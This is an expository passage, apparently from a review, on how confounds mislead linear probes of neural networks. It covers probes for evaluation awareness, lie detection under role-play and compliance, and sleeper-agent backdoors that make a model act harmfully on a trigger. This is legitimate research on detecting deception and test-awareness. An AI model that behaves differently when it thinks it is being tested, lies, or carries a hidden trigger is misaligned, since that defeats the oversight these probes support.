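If nearly all the nouns in a data set are long and nearly all the verbs are short, these probes have about the same overall accuracy. On the short nouns and long verbs, where word length predicts the wrong answer, their accuracy ranges from 93% to 7%.

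A probe that scores 50% on the conflicting words could simply have stopped working there. If it scores 7%, it must still be detecting something that now points to the wrong answer, as with Roth and colleagues' decoder. Testing on all four groups equally hides this, because a probe that detects only length then scores exactly 50%.

We need the probe's accuracy on both the conflicting words and the others. Klein (2026) warns in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that a score tracking the reverse of the confound also passes a test on the conflicting words alone. With a = 0 and b = −1.5, the probe would get 93% of the conflicting words right and 7% of the others.

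### Prompts that look like tests

Sometimes the data contain no conflicting examples. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a linear probe to tell from a language model's activations whether a problem called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning. The probe was 100% accurate, but each kind of problem came from a different data set, so it might only have recognised the data set. When the researchers regressed out the data set, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains the whole result.

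That conclusion goes too far. The data set and the reasoning label are the same variable here, so regressing out one removes the other, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the layer encoded the kind of reasoning. Neither the 100% nor the 33.5% is therefore evidence about whether the layer encodes it. To test for encoding, researchers would need, for example, deductive problems written in the format of the inductive ones.

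In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) constructed such examples for a different claim, that language models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers usually train probes for this distinction on benchmark questions and real users' requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova added users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a set of dialogues designed for testing. The table shows how often probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model output "evaluation".

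| Prompts | Intended answer | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

When the format and the intended answer conflict, the usual probe is right less than 3% of the time, much like the pure length probe. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets. A formal style can't explain it either, because the probe labelled almost none of the users' requests "evaluation" when they were rewritten in academic prose without the benchmark format.

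The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Both sets of users' requests came from one collection of chats, while the evaluation prompts came from other data sets. The test used held-out prompts from the same sources, so the probe could have learned to recognise where a prompt came from. The opening line of a dialogue also gives little sign that it belongs to a test. Devbunova calls this set a proxy and does not claim that models are unaware of being evaluated.

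Format may also not be a confound here, because a multiple-choice question with four options is good evidence of a test, whoever first asked it, and a model that recognised tests might use that evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in framing. But some of the framings explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so the probe could still be detecting particular words.

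Researchers can sometimes find examples where the confound doesn't predict the answer, without having to rewrite existing ones. A probe trained to predict whether a model will answer correctly may only detect questions about events after the model's training cutoff, because the model usually gets those wrong. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore adds questions about obscure facts from before the cutoff that the model also gets wrong.

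Many studies test a probe on another data set. This can reveal that the probe is unreliable, but a new data set changes many things at once, so a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the confound. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) attributes such a drop in probes for language proficiency to their reliance on language and topic. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found that probes for malicious requests transferred poorly, but they then showed that simple n-gram classifiers performed comparably and ran controlled experiments on cleaned data sets. They concluded that the probes had learned trigger words and patterns of instruction rather than harmfulness.

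### Changing only the confound

A probe can classify every conflicting example correctly and still respond to the confound. In a simple case from Klein, T is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, N is defined the same way for the confound, and the probe's score is T + 0.5N. Examples with the feature score 1 or 1.5, and examples without it score 0 or 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 classifies all of them correctly, yet the score changes by 0.5 whenever N changes.

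Klein therefore measured the score itself, using edits meant to change only the confound:

shift = change in score after the edit / average difference in score between the two classes

In the example, the shift is 0.5. A shift of 1 would mean that changing the confound moves the score as much as changing the feature does.

One set of probes predicted whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, with opinion of the food as the confound. The two opinions agreed in 90% of the training reviews. On data with the same rate of agreement, the best probe on a Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.966. Nine probes were statistically equivalent to the best, but changing only what the review said about the food shifted their "service" scores by 0.54 to 0.83, which for some of them was most of the way to the other class. The 37 probes within 0.01 of the best scored between 0.44 and 0.69 on reviews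 where the two opinions conflicted.

Probes that separated surgeons' biographies from nurses' are closer to the T + 0.5N case. On the same model, the near-best probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.97 when gender conflicted with the usual pattern. But changing only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name shifted their outputs by 9% to 42% of the gap between the professions.

Klein also compared two confounds in the same collection of product reviews. Negations such as "not" are about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. Klein selected training reviews so that each confound in turn matched the sentiment 90% of the time. The median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. The probes had thus learned to rely on first-person words, which are normally unrelated to sentiment,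 because the training data linked the two.

When the training data contained no such link, the average shift mostly disappeared, though for restaurant reviews it still reached 0.28 in some probes. The edits are also imperfect, and Klein kept only the ones that two language models judged to have changed the confound and nothing else important, which left 41% of the restaurant edits.

### Objects on a random background

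Researchers can separate an object in an image from its usual surroundings by replacing the background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, whose probes could detect horses fairly well without any horses in their training data, also tested ordinary probes by cutting each object out of its picture and putting it in front of a random scene. The ordinary probes' average accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

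Visualisations suggested that the probe for cars had been using roads and vegetation, and that the probe for buildings had often been using an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

The researchers also trained probes to mark the object's location in the picture, which should discourage them from using the background. In the best version, accuracy fell only from 73% on ordinary pictures to 61% on altered ones. These probes did worse than the others on ordinary pictures but better on altered ones, so picking the probe with the highest ordinary accuracy would have favored one that relied more on the background.

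Even 61% is low. The layer may encode many of these objects weakly, but the network may also process a horse pasted into a random scene differently because the picture is unnatural. The fall from 83% to 55% therefore probably overstates how much the ordinary probes depended on background.

### Lie detectors and role-play

Probes that detect whether a language model is lying face several confounds at once. A model trained to be honest usually finds true answers more likely than false ones, and a true answer usually complies with its instructions. To separate these properties, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests:

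- **Likelihood:** The model sees a quiz in which false answers earn points and most earlier answers are false. It then finds a false answer to the next question more likely than the true one.
- **Persona belief:** The instructions describe a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leave the model free to give either answer.
- **Compliance:** The instructions ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

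They also had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The models gave true answers as an ordinary assistant and false ones in character. Most earlier probes separated these answers well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3. But a probe could tell which answers were false from the instructions alone, so they also placed both answers after the character's instructions, where the true answer breaks character and is less likely than the false one.

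They tested eight earlier probes, plus one of those probes adapted to chat. The table gives AUROCs for five of these and for a new probe. "Role-play" means the version in which both answers come after the same instructions.

| Training data | Role-play: Llama 3.3 | Role-play: Gemma 3 | Role-play: Gemma 4 | Compliance: Llama 3.3 | Compliance: Gemma 3 | Compliance: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
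| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.824 | 0.201 | 0.547 | 0.069 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Characters with a motive to be honest or deceive | 0.819 | 0.751 | 0.838 | 0.393 | 0.113 | 0.795 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.955 | 0.032 | 0.989 | 0.355 |
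| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 | 0.141 | 0.625 | 0.990 |
| New probe | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on compliance, and most were close to zero. These probes were ranking answers by whether the answers followed the bracket rule. The exception, built from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.196 on the original role-play answers and 0.000 on persona belief, so its high score looks like the reversed result that Klein warns about.

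The new probe was also trained on true and false statements, but in a third of its training examples the true answer disobeyed the instructions. For example, the instructions might tell the model to answer "No" to every question, including whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" was still labeled "honest". The models assigned more than 99% probability to the false but obedient answer, so the true answer in these examples was also the unlikely one.

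A perfect compliance score is unsurprising after such training, as the researchers acknowledge. The role-play results are better evidence, because those characters were not in the probe's training data. On Llama, adding the new examples to the same topics used for the earlier chat-format probe raised the role-play score from 0.885 to 0.975. The new probe still performed poorly in some cases, such as a British wizard on Gemma 3, where its AUROC was 0.693.

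Compliance and likelihood don't fully explain the earlier failures. On Llama, the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict information scored only 0.032 on compliance but 0.901 on role-play, even though the true answer breaks the instructions in both. The model may represent obeying a rule about brackets differently from staying in character.

The researchers did rule out one other explanation, that probes fail whenever someone inserts an answer the model would not have given. When both answers came after the ordinary assistant's instructions, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 on Llama, compared with 0.328 when they came after the character's instructions.

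Training on separated data also depends on having labels for the property of interest. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels for the task or only labels for an easier one. On political statements whose truth was unrelated to their leaning, nearly all the methods classified by leaning, even when prompted for truth. On maths problems, most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution.

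### A probe that does better than the wording

Some probes lose less accuracy when the wording is misleading. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict, before the model starts to answer, what a user's request requires. The probes predicted whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does.

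The researchers then wrote 220 requests, each with a misleading cue for one of these three judgements. In one request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that answering requires looking up current stock levels, but the answer is in the request. The table compares probes on a Llama model with three classifiers that use only the text. One classifier is based on word counts, one on words and short letter strings, and one on sentence embeddings from a separate model.

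| Judgement with the misleading cue | Probe | Text-only classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 73% | 56–65% |
| Needs processing | 67% | 44–56% |
| Changes something in the world | 97% | 75–79% |
| All 220 requests | 79% | 62% |

The probes evidently use more than these classifiers could learn from the wording. On three other models, the probes also got all three judgements right for the same request more often than the text-only classifiers did.

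But the cues were only partly reversed. The text-only classifiers still scored 62%, which suggests that much of the wording still pointed to the right answer. If the misleading words had fully reversed what the classifiers had learned, they should have scored well below 50%, as Devbunova's usual probe did.

The probes also lost a lot of accuracy on the misleading requests. The Llama probes got all three judgements right on 94% of ordinary test requests and 60% of misleading ones. The text-only classifiers fell further, from 83–86% to 36–39%. The probes seem to combine the intended property with some surface cues, as in the middle rows of the noun and verb table.

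The researchers' best result, on whether a request changes something in the world, is their weakest evidence of abstract understanding. They labelled requests by their explicit verbs, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user means to book one. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the main verb.

### When the feature is encoded differently

A probe may fail on new data because the network encodes the feature differently there. For example, the Othello layer from the previous section contains information about whose turn it is and whether each disc is "mine" or "theirs". If a researcher trains a linear probe for black discs only on positions where black is about to move, the probe will learn to detect "mine". When white is about to move, it will get every disc wrong, even though each disc's colour can still be worked out from the layer.

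Something similar may happen with probes for truth. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 to separate right from wrong answers to yes/no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe now scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give, so they trained a new one that included opposite-day examples.

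The new probe stayed fairly reliable on general science questions during long conversations, but its scores reversed again on questions about the conversation's topic. In one conversation, the model's lines described spiritual powers and eventually called the model a god. Replaying a script written by another model was enough to reverse the scores.

The probe might still have been following a confound, such as what the character in the conversation would say, or the model might have changed which statements it represents as true. Von Klinski's group avoids part of this question by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. But if a probe follows a character's beliefs, this definition counts its answers as errors, even though the probe might be tracking a real property of the model.

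If a fresh probe trained in the new setting succeeds where the old one failed, the activations still contain information that predicts the feature, though the fresh probe may rely on a new confound.

### Confounds that nobody varied

Passing a test rules out only the confounds that the test separated from the feature. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the likelihood, persona belief and compliance tests, but 0.171 on the role-play test. The first three scores alone would normally count as strong evidence that the probe tracks truth. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably further confounds that nobody has found yet.

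Alternatively, the probe may fail only when several known confounds oppose truth at the same time. Role-play reverses both likelihood and compliance, while each of the three tests targets one confound. Crossing truth with all three confounds would take 2⁴ = 16 groups of examples, and each additional binary confound would double that number.

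## Intervening on a network to see whether decoded information is used

A probe can pass every test described so far and still detect something the network never uses, like the unused reading on the wall thermometer in the earlier example. Some philosophers would say that such a reading doesn't represent the temperature, because a state represents something only if the system uses it to stand for that thing. Researchers can test for use in a network by changing its activations and measuring the effect on the output.

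### Why carrying information may not be enough

Smoke carries information about fire whether or not anything uses that information. By the same reasoning, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that a state with high mutual information is a representation only if it also plays a role that depends on its content.

Another argument concerns mistakes. Suppose a state in a network is normally activated by dogs, but a horse in poor light also activates it. We would like to say the state represents a dog and the horse caused an error. But the state's activity fits "dog, or horse in poor light" even better, and on that reading there was no error. We can't tell from correlation which reading is right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this Fodor's disjunction problem, after the philosopher Jerry Fodor. One influential answer is that a state's content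 depends on its function, including how later parts of the system use it. If they use the state as a sign of a dog, the horse caused an error.

### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that decodable information is strong evidence of what brain activity represents. They reconstruct the argument for it roughly as follows:

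1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart, the activity contains information about them.
2. If a pattern of activity represents a condition, the information must be decodable, because the rest of the brain has to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the brain can use.
4. A linear decoder is similar enough to the brain's own decoding to stand in for it.
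5. So if a linear decoder succeeds, the activity probably represents the condition.

Premise 2 is that represented information is decodable, but the conclusion requires that decodable information is represented. The argument relies on the similarity between linear decoders and the brain to fill this gap, and Ritchie and colleagues argue that this similarity is not enough. Neuroscientists distrust nonlinear decoders because these can extract information that the brain could not. Linear decoders have a similar problem, since they exploit any difference a weighted sum can detect, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, V1 neurons represent orientation, but a decoder may be using a coarse map or the edges of the stimulus.

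Trusting only the regions with the best decoding doesn't help, because they may not be the ones specialised for the feature. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study in which decoding of motion was 86% accurate in V1 but only 65% in V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Poor decoding doesn't reliably show that a region lacks the information, either. In macaques, a decoder could not identify faces from scans of the anterior face patches, although single-neuron recordings show that neurons there strongly represent identity.

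All this counts against relying on decoding alone. Ritchie and colleagues accept that decoding can support a claim about representation when other evidence also supports it.

### Harding's conditions for a language model

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, splits a network at the layer under study. Earlier layers turn the input into an activation, and later layers turn that activation into an output. Harding proposes three conditions for saying that the layer represents a property.

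The first requirement, *information*, is that the activations carry information about the property, which a successful probe can show. The second, *use*, is that the network uses this information for its task. To test for use, a researcher changes an activation so that it carries less information about the property but the same information about everything else. If the output gets worse, the network was using the information.

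The third condition, *misrepresentation*, is that the activation can represent the property incorrectly. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation to indicate a noun and leaves everything else the same. If the suspicion is right, BERT should give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

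Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. A change that removes information must make every plausible, successful probe for the property less certain, while probes for other properties keep nearly the same predictions. In practice, researchers can train only some of these probes and must choose which other properties to check, so the test of use also depends on whether they have thought of the confounds. If two properties are too closely correlated to change separately, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the layer represents.

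*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions much like the information and use conditions but drops the misrepresentation condition. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, as Harding does. Under Harding's definition, a layer could represent tense during one task but not another.

### The case for counting unused information

Many neuroscientists count information as encoded even if the network doesn't use it. Ritchie and colleagues quote Kriegeskorte and Kievit, who call a property explicitly represented if it can be read out with a linear combination of neurons' activity. On this view, the information only has to be available for use. This makes sense for a system that does many things. A language model may use a verb's tense several words later or not at all, and it would be odd to say that it encoded the tense only in the sentences where it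 later used it.

Some practical uses of probes don't require the network to use the decoded information. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a harmful behaviour. The probe detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. A probe can serve as a warning system if the activations differ reliably, even when we don't know how the model produces the behaviour.

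The two sides disagree partly about terminology, since both can accept that information may be available but unused. But confounds remain a problem even if we don't require that the information be used. A later neuron, like a probe, could read out a signal that comes from the edge of a grating, but this would not make the signal about orientation.

### Properties that the training task did not need

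In 2020, two groups tested whether networks used the information that probes found in them. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They made similar versions with only singular subjects or only singular objects.

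They then probed the networks for the property they had held constant and compared them with networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. These are the probe accuracies for a network that averages its activations over all the words in a sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Ordinary training | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
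| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Most of this information probably came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started a network of this kind with random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In separate experiments with artificial data, probes decoded properties well above chance even when they were random noise with respect to the task.

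The automatic method for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the original probing labels only 89% of the time, but a few misplaced sentences are unlikely to explain such similar accuracies. More importantly, the experiment shows only that the networks did not need tense. They might still have used it, and finding out would require removing it.

### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the information that probes decode from it. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the part of each activation that lay along the probe's direction. Freeman and colleagues used the same formula to remove the angular map from V1, with the sine wave in place of the probe's weights. One removal may leave other directions that predict the property, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the result, removed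 its direction too, and repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always giving the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

Removing anything from an activation may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives results from BERT's last layer when the input included the word to be predicted. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

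| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

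Probes could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero (p = 0.87). They concluded that probe accuracy does not indicate how important a property is to the task.

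Six properties are too few to support that conclusion, because a rank correlation across six has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. Ranking the properties by the effect of their removal also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. If they are ranked instead by how much more damage their removal did than random removal, the correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.58. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because they show that a property can be easy to decode from a layer but make no measurable difference to what follows.

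The results for dependency labels are hard to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it does in training, the procedure removed all 768, and accuracy fell from 57% to 4.7% with both the real and the random removal. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether BERT uses dependency labels to predict hidden words.

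Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than the property itself. They gave the correct labels back to BERT and retrained its final step. For visible words, accuracy recovered to at least 93% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74%. Retraining alone can improve accuracy by 3 or 4 points, so a full recovery doesn't prove that they removed only the property.

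### How removal inherits the confound

Removing a concept depends on the probe having found the right direction. Even when Kumar and colleagues made the data as favourable as possible for learning only the concept, the probe still gave some weight to other features. They conclude that this limits any interpretation method based on such a probe.

The four points used earlier to illustrate their proof, each written as (concept, confound), are an example of what can go wrong. The probe with the widest margin has direction (1, 1), so it weights the concept and the confound equally.

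| Label | Original activation | After removing the probe's direction | With only the concept removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Positive | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, −1) |
| Negative | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Negative | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 1) |

After one removal, two examples still contain the concept and the other two have lost the confound. A second probe would find the direction (1, −1), and removing that too would leave every example at (0, 0). A network that used only the confound would then fail, and a researcher might conclude that it had been using the concept.

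The random control would not reveal this mistake. Removing two random directions from a layer with hundreds of dimensions would do little damage, so the concept would appear to matter by comparison. Giving the correct labels back to the network would help, because they don't predict the confound in these examples, so they couldn't restore what the network had lost. If the labels did predict the confound well, accuracy would largely recover and the mistake would go unnoticed.

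Harding raises two further problems with linear removal. It can leave information that later layers read nonlinearly, much as the first linear Othello probe missed most of the board. It can also be too strong, because a test of use only needs to make the property less certain, but repeated projection continues until linear probes can no longer decode it. This increases the risk of damaging other properties.

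Barez and colleagues describe activation patching as an alternative. A researcher runs the network on an input with the feature, takes the part of the activation along the probe's direction, and substitutes it for the same part of the activation for an input without the feature. If the output shifts towards the feature, the network uses something along that direction. But if the direction mixes the feature with a confound, patching changes both. In the example above, any change along (1, 1) alters the concept and the confound by the same amount.

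### When the rest of the system compensates

A network may also use a feature and still give the same output when that feature is removed, because it has another copy of the feature or another way to get the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers disabled some of a language model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Later components partly compensated, and how much they compensated varied between inputs.

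An immediate effect can mislead too. When researchers briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but after a permanent lesion the singing recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive the region's signals. The breakdown therefore doesn't show that the region itself performs the missing function.

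For this reason, they ask separately what information a component represents, whether later computation uses it, and what role the component plays. They recommend predicting, before intervening, which later quantities should change and which should not. They use "represented" to mean roughly what Harding means by carrying information, so the same word can express a much weaker claim in one paper than in another.

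Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, identified features inside the language model Gemma 2 that contribute to a toxicity probe's score and features that contribute to the model's next token. Disabling the features that mattered only to the probe lowered its average score from 103 to 41 but never changed the next token. When they instead disabled the features that mattered only to the next token, that token changed every time and the average score was 102.

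They conclude that the model uses separable mechanisms to encode a concept and to produce its output. But they built the probe-only group by excluding every feature they found to matter for the next token, which partly explains why the tokens did not change. Disabling the features that mattered to both the probe and the next token lowered the score by 66 and changed the token in 38% of cases. The model might also use toxicity information for later tokens, which this test did not measure.

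### Linking brain signals to behaviour

Neuroscientists can rarely remove a decoded pattern from a person's brain, so they look for a link with behaviour. Hu and colleagues report that Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) could decode an object's category across much of the visual system, but that only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

Ritchie and colleagues describe a similar result from 2007. People judged shapes in a scanner, and researchers could decode the shape's category from both the retinotopic areas and the lateral occipital cortex, a later visual area. Decoding from the lateral occipital cortex worked only when the person answered correctly, while decoding from the retinotopic areas worked about equally well on correct and incorrect trials. This suggests that only the signal in the lateral occipital cortex guided the answers.

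Ritchie and colleagues consider such links useful but insufficient, because a signal can correlate with behaviour without the brain using it. They prefer to test a model of how the brain would use the signal. For example, if people decide by comparing activity with a boundary, they should respond faster when the activity is farther from it, and two studies found this pattern. This prediction is more specific, but the evidence is still correlational, since an unusually clear picture could both move the activity away from the boundary and speed up the response.

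### Correlated concepts across layers

Another approach to correlated concepts, *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome the network predicts.

Suppose sex explains 50% of the variance in an activation, and income is related to the activation only because it has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Income alone appears to explain 0.6² × 50% = 18% of the variance. If we account for sex first, income adds nothing. ICON finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations, then divides up the variance, starting with the concept that has the largest weight in each combination.

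Rane and colleagues tested this on networks that classify pictures of skin lesions. They trained one network on pictures without an artificial microscope lens, then tested it on data where the lens was correlated with melanoma. As the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the lens's share of the linear probe's total score for all concepts rose to as much as 12%. With ICON, its share was less than 1% in the last two layers.

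ICON found the lens in that network's early layers because it was visible in the pictures, but the later layers filtered it out. In a network trained with the lens on 40% of melanoma pictures, the lens remained prominent up to the output. Comparing layers can therefore suggest which encoded concepts also influence the prediction.

They also studied a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex no longer predicted drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports that attribution.

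ICON still makes mistakes. In simulations where the right answer was known, its error in the last layer before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. By convention, it also assigns shared variance to the stronger concept, so it could miss a concept the network uses if a close correlate has a larger weight. It assumes linear encoding and can identify only concepts that researchers have labelled, but it does report how much variance those concepts leave unexplained. In a network that predicts age from brain scans, this was about 22% of the variance in the output.

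ICON doesn't change the activations, so it can't show by itself that a concept affects the output. Rane and colleagues recommend using it to choose candidates for more targeted tests.
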